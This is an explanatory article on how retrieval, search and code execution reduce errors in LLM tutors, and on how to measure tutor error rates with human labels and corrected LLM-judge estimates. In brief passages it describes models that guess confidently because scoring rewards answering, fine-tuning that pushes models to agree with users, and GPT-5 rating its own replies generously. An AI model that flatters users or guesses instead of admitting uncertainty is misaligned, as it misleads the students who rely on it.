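# Using search, retrieval and code execution to reduce errors in AI tutors: how it is done and what has been shown to help

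## Why AI tutors make errors and what a tool can supply

An AI tutor is a program that answers students' questions, comments on their work and gives hints in ordinary language. In an LLM tutor, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes the replies. LLM tutors sound competent on nearly any school subject, but they also state false facts, miscalculate, and mark correct work as wrong. One way to reduce these errors is to give the model external resources, called tools, such as the course's own materials, a search engine, a program that does the arithmetic, or a worked solution. Which errors a tool can fix depends on what causes them, and the causes start with how a model produces text.

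### How a model writes a reply

An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It computes how probable each possible token is given the text so far, picks one and appends it. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, explains that developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text that ends at a fixed date, the knowledge cutoff. In fine-tuning, human feedback steers it toward helpful behavior, but also toward agreeing with the user. Unless someone connects a tool, the model looks nothing up and produces a plausible continuation that may be false.

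A confident, plausible falsehood of this sort is usually called a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces hallucinations to a simpler task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. It proves that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that task. Models seldom make grammar or spelling mistakes because both follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a birthday mentioned in a single obituary follows no pattern. For arbitrary facts like this, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because the training text repeats them many times.

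This is why the errors are fluent. Grammar is what the model learns best, but good grammar is no evidence that the date in a sentence is right. A tutor is fairly reliable on the quadratic formula and much less reliable on a labor strike that only one regional history describes.

The bound applies to pretraining. Later training lowers the error rate, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination has fallen substantially since the early models. They attribute part of the remaining hallucination to how benchmarks are scored. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always answers outscores one that says it doesn't know. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, but was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer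 errors.

Miscalculation has a different source. An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. The model receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), spelled the word out and counted correctly. Some errors therefore become less common or disappear with a better model, so a developer should check that the chosen model still makes an error before building a tool to prevent it. The choice of model can make a large difference. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) used GPT-5 to check tutor replies for factual errors, and it passed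 96.2% of its own replies and 38.1% of those by the small model GPT-4.1-nano.

### Four kinds of tutor error

"Hallucination" is too broad a word for choosing a tool. It helps more to sort errors by what the tutor got wrong.

- **A false fact.** A history tutor dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1918, a year too early.
- **A wrong calculation or inference.** An algebra tutor solves 3x − 5 = 16 and arrives at x = 6 instead of x = 7.
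- **A wrong verdict on the student's work.** A student answers 0.5, the answer key has 1/2, and the tutor marks the answer wrong.
- **A true answer that does not match the course.** A statistics tutor divides by n in the standard deviation when the course divides by n − 1.

Errors in judging student work are a separate category because a model can get the subject matter right and still misread the student. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of LLM feedback on statistics exams, found that some feedback rejected correct answers. Some exam tasks provided an intermediate value that students could work from, but the feedback overlooked this and marked the student's answer incorrect. About 7% of the comments contained an error. Of these, 137 were on incorrect student answers and 30 on correct ones, though the two groups of answers were about the same size, so the students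 who most needed sound feedback were the most likely to get a faulty comment. In math tutoring, Petukhova and colleagues found replies that invented details of the student's solution or used a wrong number from the problem.

A mismatch with the course is the hardest kind of error to see from outside. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025 that some errors can't be detected from the question and reply alone, as when a user asks about phones, means land lines, and gets an answer about cell phones. They leave such cases out of their definition of error. Similarly, a grader who has only the question and the reply would pass both n and n − 1, so a general test of hallucination will not count this error.

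### What happens in a tool call

A tool call is a request the model makes to outside software, whose result goes back into the text the model reads before it answers. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the process into five steps. With the algebra problem above they would run like this:

1. The application, meaning the tutoring program around the model, sends the model the student's question and a list of available tools. Each entry gives a name, a description and the inputs the tool takes. One entry might be an equation solver that takes an equation as text.
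2. The model returns a request in place of a reply: run the solver on "3x − 5 = 16".
3. The application runs the solver. The model itself executes nothing. Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, a course page, puts a check of the request before this step.
4. The application sends everything back to the model, now with the solver's output, "x = 7".
5. The model writes its reply to the student, or requests another call.

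Only the third step is exact. The model can make errors before it, when choosing a tool and writing the input, and after it, when turning "x = 7" into something a student can use. By default the model also decides whether to call a tool at all, though a developer can force a call. One of the models that Petukhova and colleagues trained for tutoring frequently copied a wrong number from the problem or from the student's solution. A tutor with that weakness could send the solver the wrong equation, which the solver would then solve exactly.

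Two common techniques are retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and code execution. In RAG, software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model together with the student's question. In code execution, the model writes a program, and a protected environment runs it and returns the output to the model. Retrieval can also happen without a request from the model. For example, the application can search the course notes for every question before the model starts its answer, and it can add a worked solution to the prompt in the same way.

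### Which tool can fix which error

The table sets out what each tool can fix in principle. Whether it does so in a working tutor is a separate, empirical matter.

| Tool | What it supplies | Errors it can fix | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from course materials | Passages from the textbook, slides or syllabus | Mismatch with the course; false facts that the materials cover | Topics outside the materials; calculations |
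| Web search | Current pages on almost any topic | False facts, especially rare or recent ones | Calculations; the course's own conventions; pages that are wrong |
| Code execution or algebra software | Exact results | Wrong calculations; wrong verdicts on a final answer | Problems that the model sets up wrongly |
| Reference solution | A solution known to be correct | Wrong verdicts; wrong results on that problem | Problems without such a solution; students who take another valid route |
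| Proof checker | A check of each step in a formal proof | Wrong inferences; wrong verdicts on proofs | The translation of a student's prose into formal language |

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a question-answer database with a calculator, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It would make a very poor tutor because students ask open-ended questions. An LLM tutor with tools falls between this system and a model that relies on prediction alone, and it can still make errors wherever it goes beyond what the tools returned.

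The case for retrieval is clearest for book and article references. These tend to appear many times in training text, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Search is useful for fewer things than its popularity implies. The 2025 preprint points out that it may not help with miscalculation. When a search turns up no confident answer, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

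Running code removes arithmetic errors but doesn't check whether the problem was set up correctly. In the statistics exams, 30 of the faulty comments came from the model assuming the wrong scale for a variable in a regression, and software would have run the regression despite that mistake.

When Petukhova and colleagues gave some of their tutors the correct solution, a flag for whether the student was right, or both, factual accuracy generally rose. They treat those results as an upper bound. Where nobody has prepared a solution, the system has to solve the problem itself, and its mistakes can carry over into the feedback. They suggest separate components for solving the problem, checking the student's work and writing the reply. Even with the solution, a model may still miss errors, as *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) reports. For proofs,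 *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a stricter division of labor, in which the LLM handles the conversation and a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a formal proof, handles the reasoning.

### Errors that none of these tools touch

When a tutor miscopies a number from the problem, the correct number is already in the model's input, so a tool has no missing information to supply. Petukhova and colleagues reduced this error through further training instead. They made 20,000 extra pairs of replies, with altered numbers in one reply of each pair, and trained the model to prefer the other. The share of factually correct replies rose by about ten percentage points.

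A tutor's reply can also fail by giving the final answer instead of guiding the student toward it, even when the reply is accurate. GPT-5 was the most factual model in the same tests, but it often revealed the whole solution. Human judges compared it with a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for tutoring, and they preferred the smaller model in 54.3% of comparisons, although GPT-5 itself had rated only 70.1% of that model's replies factually correct. With just 35 dialogues, this is close to a tie, but on factual accuracy alone GPT-5 would have been expected to win easily. When judges preferred the smaller model, their most common reasons were that GPT-5 revealed the answer and did less to support the student's own reasoning. A reference solution could plausibly make such replies more frequent, since it puts the answer in the model's prompt.

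Tools also do not choose which of several true things to tell a student. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) cites earlier research in which LLMs adapted feedback to students' misconceptions less well than human tutors did, and more often packed several kinds of feedback into one reply. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a tutor pick out the most fundamental problem in a submission instead of listing every slip, and that it say when it cannot tell whether a solution is correct. Retrieval and code execution do not by themselves make a model admit this, and a model whose training rewarded guessing may well guess when a search returns nothing.

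A tutor can also avoid errors by saying very little. SocraticLM, a model built to teach through questions, was factually correct in about half of its replies. Petukhova and colleagues attribute part of that score to generic follow-up questions that did not address the student's mistake.

### Tool use in the research on educational agents

*LLM Agents for Education*, a survey by Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised February 2026), presents tool use as a core ability of an educational agent, meaning an LLM system that can plan, keep a memory and call outside software. Chu and colleagues write that search engines, databases and other programs let the agent overcome knowledge cutoffs and difficulties with calculation. Their table of six educational tasks lists tool use as a primary ability for two: designing curricula, and detecting and correcting students' errors.

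There is little evidence behind that second mark. The survey's section on error detection covers a system that reads students' handwritten drafts, a method for finding where a chain of mathematical reasoning goes wrong, a multi-agent framework for analyzing sequences of errors, and a benchmark. It reports no measured gain from adding a tool. For written feedback, where agents have had trouble with programming concepts such as deadlock, Chu and colleagues leave integrating search engines to future work.

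The survey proposes three directions for reducing hallucination: tutors that review and correct their own drafts, teachers who check what the system writes, and designs that follow teaching expertise. Oddly, none of these is a tool, even though the same survey introduces tools as the way to overcome the model's gaps in knowledge and arithmetic. It comes closest to proposing one in its discussion of curriculum design, where it credits knowledge graphs (structured maps of concepts and sources) with a lower risk of misinformation but gives no figure.

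The case for tools is stronger for language models in general, and Kalai and colleagues count retrieval and tool use among the effective mitigations for errors. But a tutor also has to judge a student's work and keep to a course, and results on factual questions don't automatically carry over to those tasks. Comparing the same tutor with and without the tool would settle whether they do. The survey, whose literature search ended in May 2025, includes no such comparison for error detection.

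## Measuring a tutor's errors before and after adding a tool

To find out whether a tool helps, a developer has to count the same errors in the same way with the tool on and with it off. The work runs in this order:

1. Draw a random sample of real tutoring conversations. Keep the problem, the student's work and everything else the model had in its prompt.
2. Have people who know the subject and the course read the sample and label every error by kind.
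3. Run an LLM judge, a language model that grades the tutor's replies, on the same conversations and count how often it disagrees with the human readers.
4. Put one fixed set of student questions through the tutor twice, once with the tool and once without, and grade both sets of replies.

Testing only whether the model can solve the problems itself makes tutors look much more accurate than they are. This test is easy to run because a script can check the answers against an answer key.

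### Solving problems and tutoring on them

Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Final Answers*, tested five OpenAI models on college algebra, both as problem solvers and as tutors. The problems came from Apprentice Tutors, a conventional tutoring platform that generates each problem together with its solution. Working alone, the models solved an average of 85.5% of 110 problems. To test tutoring, evaluators posed as students, gave each model 30 problems, asked for guidance without the answer, and worked through the hints. Two reviewers read the resulting 150 dialogues and passed only those in which every reply was correct. On average, 56.6% passed.

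| Model | Problems solved alone | Correct final answer when tutoring | Dialogues with no error (mean of two reviewers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 74.5% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75.0% |
| o1-mini | 91.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% |
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 90.0% | 61.7% |

The o1-mini model was the second-best solver but produced no more clean dialogues than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reviewers' notes suggest this was because some dialogues reached the right answer through wrong intermediate steps, while in others the tutor rejected a student's correct answer or marked a correct step wrong because the student had written √4 instead of 2. A solving test can't detect these last two errors because it contains no student work. All five models are now old, and current ones would probably solve nearly all of the 110 problems, which would make solving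 accuracy even less useful for comparing tutors.

The 56.6% figure is somewhat uncertain. Gupta and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 between the reviewers (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But their published counts imply that the reviewers disagreed on at least 18 dialogues, so kappa can be at most about 0.76. For o1-preview, one reviewer passed 22 of the 30 dialogues and the other passed 15. Because careful readers can differ this much, a developer should have two people label at least part of the sample and settle their disagreements before calibrating anything against the labels.

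### Labeling errors by kind

A total error count doesn't say which tool to buy. Petukhova and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the faulty replies in their tests into categories, and three of these cover most cases. Take a student who solves 3x − 5 = 16 and writes x = 6:

- **Invented student work.** The tutor criticizes the student for dividing by 5, which the student never did.
- **Invented task details.** The tutor discusses the equation 3x + 5 = 16.
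- **Wrong feedback.** The tutor accepts x = 6, or gives a wrong correction.

The mix of errors varied widely between models. Invented student work made up 78% of the faulty replies from GPT-4.1-nano. SocraticLM, the model that asks generic questions, invented task details in 60% of its faulty replies. GPT-5 had few faulty replies, and two thirds of them gave wrong feedback. Algebra software might prevent many of GPT-5's errors, but it would do little to stop GPT-4.1-nano from inventing student work. The scheme has no category for answers that are true but don't match the course, so a developer who plans to give the tutor course materials has to add one.

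The sample also needs a known balance of right and wrong student work. GPT-4.1-nano's replies were factually correct 59% of the time when the student was right and 16% when the student was wrong, so a tutor could appear to improve because the later sample contained fewer wrong student answers.

### Why published error rates lie so far apart

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports one of the lower error rates, from a classroom trial on Eedi's mathematics platform for schools. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. When a student in the tutoring group answered a question wrongly, the platform randomly assigned the session to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced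 each LearnLM draft before the student saw anything. The audit found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%.

Students tutored by LearnLM and a human supervisor working together answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points.

The 0.1% figure does not show whether tools reduce errors, because the team describe no tool calls and did not compare LearnLM with a version given less information. Every draft had unusually good support, since the prompt contained the question, the student's wrong choice, the misconception behind it and an explanation of the correct answer. The prompt also specified short messages with one question at a time, which leaves little room for false statements.

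It matters even more that the team looked for errors only in the drafts that tutors had changed. After the trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the 926 edited or rewritten drafts into categories, researchers refined the categories, and expert tutors reviewed each draft alongside its revised version and flagged errors. Nobody rechecked the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved without changes, so any errors the tutors missed were not counted. If one in a hundred of those drafts contained an error, the true total would be about 32, more than six times the published figure of five. The team also defined errors narrowly. About a third of the edits, roughly 310 messages, improved "factual or contextual clarity", but the team counted only five as errors.

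One of the five drafts the tutors corrected contained a stray phrase in Chinese characters. Another gave the student's choice as "Certain" when it was "Impossible", and a third gave the value of option C as 0.3 when it was 0.5. A fourth said the student had given 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the fifth asked for three numbers where there were two. Most of these were mistakes in following the conversation, and a calculator would have prevented few, if any.

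Other studies counted errors differently. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, the statistics exam study, the person who grades the real exam read all 2,389 comments and flagged anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student. GPT-4 had written the comments with the correct solutions supplied. A second author then checked only the flagged comments, which removes false alarms but doesn't find errors the first reader missed. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), annotators rated a course-specific model's answers for a large mathematics class and judged 75.3% fully correct and another 12% mostly correct. *From Domain Understanding to Design Readiness* (2026) reports no factual errors in 60 replies from a software engineering tutor that relied on course material. A single expert rated the replies, and zero errors in 60 is compatible with a true error rate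 of up to about 5%.

| Source | Unit | Who looked for errors | What counted | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM Team | Drafted message | Tutors, rereading edited drafts only | Factual errors | 0.1% |
| *From Domain Understanding to Design Readiness* | Reply | One expert | Factual errors | 0 of 60 |
| *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* | Feedback comment | The exam's grader, reading everything | Anything misleading for a beginner | About 7% |
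| *AI Meets Mathematics Education* | Answer | Several annotators | Anything short of fully correct | 24.7% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Whole dialogue | Two reviewers | Any error in any reply | 43.4% |

Error rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are counted by message or by dialogue. If 5% of messages contain an error and errors occur independently, about 40% of ten-message dialogues contain at least one. The LearnLM figure rises from 0.1% to at most about 1% when counted by session.

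These studies also used different models, subjects and students, so the table can't show how much of the spread comes from differences in counting. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) isolated that effect by scoring the same 2,250 dialogues under several rules. Five small open models tutored a simulated student, played by GPT-5-mini, who then attempted a new problem. When the student's answer had to match the key exactly, 42.1% of dialogues counted as successful. This rose to 81.3% when an LLM judge could also give credit for paraphrases and sound reasoning. The 39-point gap was larger than the combined effects of the tutor model, the teaching strategy and the diagnostic information. Judges from three companies gave similar results and agreed well with human annotators, so the gap isn't due to one lenient judge. A developer who changes the scoring rule and the tool at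 the same time therefore can't tell how much of the change in results came from the tool.

### Correcting for an LLM judge's mistakes

Nobody can read every conversation on a large platform, so platforms rely mostly on an LLM judge to count errors. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, describe the judge Khan Academy uses for its tutor, Khanmigo. It estimates the math error rate, which is the share of conversations containing mathematics in which the tutor gives wrong mathematics, rejects correct work or accepts wrong work. Measured against human labels, the judge flagged 5% of the conversations that had no error (the false positive rate) and missed 41% of those that did (the false negative rate). Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found, was 0.61 out of 1.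 Udeshi and colleagues call this acceptable and plan to improve the judge with more labeled data.

The raw flagged rate is therefore not the error rate. If a share *t* of conversations contains an error, the judge flags 59% of those and 5% of the rest, which comes to 0.05 + 0.54*t*. Solving for *t* gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.41)

If the judge flags 8% of conversations, the true error rate is 0.03 / 0.54, or about 5.6%, and fewer than half of the flagged conversations contain a real error. The share this judge flags is higher than the true error rate when the true rate is below about 11%, and lower when the true rate is above that.

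The share of conversations the judge flags rises much less than the true error rate. When 2% of conversations contain an error, the judge flags about 6.1%. When 3% do, it flags about 6.6%. To detect that change with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 32,000 conversations for each version of the tutor. With a perfect judge, about 3,800 would be enough. A report that accuracy held steady after a change is therefore weak evidence unless the sample was very large. The judge's F1 score also depends on how common errors are, so a score from labeled conversations doesn't carry over to live use. Khan Academy's figures imply that roughly 13% of its labeled conversations contained an error. At a true rate of 2%, the same judge's F1 would be about 0.29, and four out of five flags would be false alarms.

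Statisticians have used this formula since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. Rewritten for errors, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *t*² *g*(1 − *g*)/*m*₁] / (1 − *f* − *g*)²

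Here *p* is the flagged rate among *n* judged conversations and *t* is the corrected rate. The false positive rate *f* comes from *m*₀ hand-labeled conversations without an error, and the false negative rate *g* from *m*₁ with one. Suppose a team has judged 10,000 conversations and labeled 460 by hand, 400 without an error and 60 with one. The estimate of 5.6% then has a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 9.6%. Judging another million conversations would barely narrow the interval, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hand-labeled sample. When errors are rare, most of that uncertainty comes from the conversations without an error, so it helps to label more of those. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labeling about ten examples of each type first and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labeling between the two types.

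The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates with and without the tool, which may well be false. A tutor that quotes the textbook makes different errors from one that doesn't, and a judge may find a wrong claim more convincing when it comes with a page reference. People should therefore label some conversations from each version.

A reported defect rate can't be reliably corrected when the judge misses nearly every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges of AI agents that handle customer transactions. If a judge finds a fifth of the defects and never raises a false alarm, a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, so this correction could not recover the true rate.

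The choice of judge matters. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, had two models label 70 steps from solutions to long multiplications. GPT-4o agreed with a human expert at a kappa of 0.37, and o1, which is much better at such problems, at 0.74. The expert checked the models' labels instead of labelling the steps independently, which probably raised both figures. A model should also not judge its own replies. In tests by Petukhova and colleagues, GPT-5 gave full marks to 76% of its own factually correct replies for leaving the student something to do, while a small model trained to grade tutors gave full marks to 20% of them. The small model's overall rankings were also slightly closer to human preferences.

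### Running the comparison

Once the judge is calibrated, comparing the tutor with and without the tool is simple, provided that the model and the rest of the prompt stay the same. Using the same questions for both versions makes the test more sensitive because hard questions are hard for both. Suppose the tutor gets 60 of 1,000 questions wrong without the tool and 45 with it. If those totals came from two separate sets of questions, chance could easily explain the difference. But suppose the questions were the same, and the tool fixed 30 replies and spoiled 15 that had been right. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these 45 changed replies. It gives (30 − 15)² / 45 = 5, and chance alone would produce a result at least that large about one time in forty. Someone should read the 15 spoiled replies to see which new errors the tool introduces.

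As a control, Lee, Woo and colleagues told some tutors which misconception the student had and deliberately told others the wrong one. The success rate hardly changed, so the tutors were apparently making little use of the diagnosis. A developer can test a tool the same way by giving the tutor results from a different question. If the replies are just as good, the tool wasn't contributing much. This test has to use recorded questions or simulated students, since no real student should get those replies.

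Recorded questions test only one reply at a time, although a different reply would have led the student to write something different. Khan Academy's sets contain about 100 examples, and Udeshi and colleagues found that scores soon passed 80%, after which the confidence intervals were too wide to show further gains. They now use such sets mainly to check that a change is fit for students to see, and rely on live experiments for the rest. These experiments should run the tutor with and without the tool at the same time, with random assignment. Khan Academy's main measures rose over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because students who study during holidays are more motivated, so a tool launched in late November would have looked like a success even if it had no effect.

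One of those measures is next-item correctness, the share of students who, after tutoring, solve the next problem on the same skill without help. Khan Academy counts it within the same exercise and session, and excludes students who return to the tutor for that problem. Next-item correctness belongs beside the error rate because a tool can make the tutor's replies more accurate while students learn less, for instance if it leads the tutor to give away the answer. But the excluded students are often the ones the tutoring failed to help. The LearnLM trial used a more demanding measure, the first question of the next unit, which covers a different topic.

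### Supported by the passages, but still wrong

Retrieval systems have their own automatic scores, which are easily mistaken for measures of accuracy. RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG, includes a score called faithfulness, which measures groundedness. A language model splits the tutor's reply into separate claims, checks each against the retrieved passages and reports the share that the passages support, so a reply with four supported claims out of five scores 0.8. The score needs no answer key, so it is easy to run on every reply.

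A faithfulness score doesn't measure whether the retrieved passages were the right ones. Suppose a student asks for the standard deviation of a sample, and the search returns a page about whole populations, where the formula divides by n. A tutor that repeats the page accurately scores 1.0 and gives the student the wrong formula. A misprint in the lecture slides has the same effect. The score can also be too low. If the tutor correctly works out that 3x = 21 gives x = 7 but no passage mentions it, the claim counts as unsupported. A hint phrased as a question may contain no claim to check. Because a language model does the checking, the score also has false positives and false negatives, which a developer must measure before trusting small changes in it.

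Scores for the search step measure correctness even less directly. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a campus tutor tested on 400 turns of scripted dialogue across five courses. In every course, the system stayed on the intended topic for at least 90% of follow-up questions, but 93 turns ended without a matching passage. According to the paper, the topic scores don't show whether the explanations were correct.

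A faithfulness score is most useful when the search finds little relevant text. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026) reports that when the retrieved text gave no clear guidance, the model made assumptions without indicating that the information was missing. The retrieved passages don't support such claims, so a low score can point a reviewer to them. The same evaluation graded correctness and helpfulness separately. Replies adequately addressed 93% of conceptual questions but only 62% of questions about course logistics, such as deadlines, where a student can't work out the answer and the tutor has to find it.

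## Retrieving answers from course materials

An AI tutor can use a course's own documents to answer questions such as when an assignment is due or whether to divide by n or n − 1, provided that the model is given the right page. Before students use a RAG tutor, its developer collects and cleans the documents, splits them into passages and builds a searchable index. When a student asks a question, the model's prompt includes instructions on how closely to follow the retrieved passages, how to cite them and what to do if none of them is relevant.

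### Choosing and cleaning the documents

A single index can usually cover a whole course. O'Dell and DeOrio (2025), in *Specialist vs. Generalist Generative AI for Student Learning*, built six chatbots for a university course on web systems. Five covered one programming project each, and the sixth covered all five. Instructors gave the bots 340 questions from the course forum and graded the replies. The broad bot was correct on 80% and the narrow bots on 77%, a difference chance easily explains, and both were helpful on 70%. O'Dell and DeOrio attribute part of this result to the projects having little overlap, which made the right documents easy to tell apart. They did not test a course whose topics overlap more.

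One course may contradict another on a convention, such as whether to divide by n or n − 1 when calculating variance. CourseChat, the business school tutor in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, keeps a separate index for each course offering, since even two sections of the same course may use different materials.

Adding documents can also make the search worse. The tutor in *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* leaves past exams and quizzes out of its search because they resemble students' questions so closely that they could push the lecture notes out of the results. CourseChat ranks original lectures and readings above generated study aids. It also excludes navigation pages, which is worth copying. In a test on a machine learning course, Wright (2027), in *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes*, found that the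 search missed the right page on two of 45 single-topic questions and returned navigation pages both times.

Much of the cleaning is manual. *An Explication and Classroom Field Study* (Bailenson, You and colleagues, 2026) describes VHIL-E, a chatbot about the research of Stanford's Virtual Human Interaction Lab and the virtual reality course that teaches it. Its index holds about 10,000 passages from 2.3 million words of papers, books, talks and slides. Scripts removed some unwanted text, such as reference lists, advertisements and links to related articles, but people did most of the cleaning by hand. Formulas need particular care because if the conversion of a scanned page drops a minus sign, the tutor will repeat the wrong formula and cite the textbook for it.

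Cleaning the files doesn't correct mistakes in the original course materials, so misprints on slides and outdated rules still go into the index. O'Dell and DeOrio's index held forum threads from three semesters, with answers by students as well as instructors, and most replies drew on at least one thread. Storing the date, author and page number with each passage lets the application prefer current, official documents, and the tutor needs similar details for its citations. In *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, Gray and Hobbs (2026) store the session, document title and slide number with each passage in Beacon, their tutor for programming students.

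### Cutting documents into passages

A passage should be short enough to stay on one topic and long enough to make sense alone. If a cut separates "divide by n − 1" from the sentence that limits the rule to samples, the tutor may apply the rule to a whole population. Developers often let neighboring passages overlap to reduce this risk.

The best passage length is less clear than the advice suggests. Bailenson and colleagues compared uniform passages of 500 tokens with lengths fitted to the type of document, from 200–400 tokens for talks to 500–800 for books. The fitted lengths changed GPT-5's score on a test of 231 multiple-choice questions by at most 2.3 percentage points. That difference may be due to chance, since GPT-5 with no index scored 88.3% in one batch of runs and 86.9% in another. In *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding*, Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues (2026) chose passages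 of 512 characters for technical subjects and 1,000 for the humanities for a tutor inside the Moodle learning platform. They based the choice on scores from an LLM judge. At roughly four characters per token, the longer of these passages is about half the length of a 500-token passage.

The research review in *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) reports that the same search settings give results of different quality in different disciplines, and that generic rules for splitting text break up source code in ways that don't affect ordinary prose. For a programming course, it makes sense to split code between functions instead of after a fixed number of characters. In mathematics, a page break may separate a theorem from its proof, so the application can add the neighboring page to each result.

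When a tutor covers only a short unit, it may be better to put the whole unit in the prompt than to retrieve passages from it. Wright tested Claude Opus 5 on 59 questions about 12 pages of course notes. In one version, software split the pages into 21 passages and retrieved five for each question. In the other, the model read a fixed set of page sections that covered all the questions. GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, scored the answers 9.05 out of 10 on average with retrieved passages and 9.95 with the fixed set. The gap was about twice as large on questions that drew on several pages (8.14 against 9.93). Wright presents the result as a case for organizing a course as a linked wiki, but acknowledges that the wiki version, which used the fixed set, had no search that could fail. The experiment therefore mainly measures what a tutor loses when it sees only selected passages.

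### Turning passages into vectors and ranking them

An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The application turns the student's question into a vector with the same model and compares it with every passage, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

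Here q is the question's vector and d the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on direction. With vectors of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (5, 0) gets 15/25, or 0.60. The application sorts the passages by this score and gives the model the top few.

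A high score means that the passage and the question are about similar things, not that the passage answers the question.

Keyword search is the older alternative. BM25, a standard method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for the passage's length. GraphRAG, a newer method from Microsoft, has a language model extract the people, places and concepts in the documents, link them in a graph and summarize each group of related items. A search then returns parts of the graph and the summaries.

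In *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested all three on a 628-page undergraduate mathematics textbook. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question about each page, and two of the researchers, who had studied from the book, kept 477 of them. The table shows how often each method found the page a question was based on.

| Search method | Right page ranked first | Right page in top 5 | Right page in top 10 |
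|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large (embedding) | 68.6% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| nv-embed-v2 (embedding) | 58.5% | 91.2% | 96.4% |
| BM25 (keywords) | 57.9% | 85.5% | 92.9% |
| text-embedding-3-large (embedding) | 54.9% | 89.3% | 93.3% |
| gte-large (embedding) | 46.1% | 79.9% | 88.1% |
| multilingual-e5 (embedding) | 45.7% | 79.5% | 87.0% |

GraphRAG does not rank pages. Its results included the right page for 84.5% or 91.4% of questions, depending on the language model it used, but they contained about 47,000 tokens per question, compared with about 3,700 for five textbook pages.

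Keyword search beat two of the five embedding models at every cutoff and costs almost nothing to run, so it is a sensible starting point. All these figures would probably be lower with real students' questions, and the keyword figure would probably fall the most. The test questions shared 72% of their words with the pages they came from, but a student might ask "why do we take one off the bottom?", which shares few words with a page on degrees of freedom.

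Passing several pages to the model covers most near misses. When the best method ranked a wrong page first, that page was within two pages of the right one 46% of the time and in a different chapter 35% of the time. Passing more than ten passages seems to add little. Ostrowska and colleagues found that going from 10 to 15 brought in irrelevant text without finding more of what the answer needed. Asking a language model to reorder the results can make them less accurate. When GPT-4o-mini reordered the top five pages, the best method's first-place accuracy fell from 68.6% to 59.3%, and the model sometimes named pages that the search had not returned.

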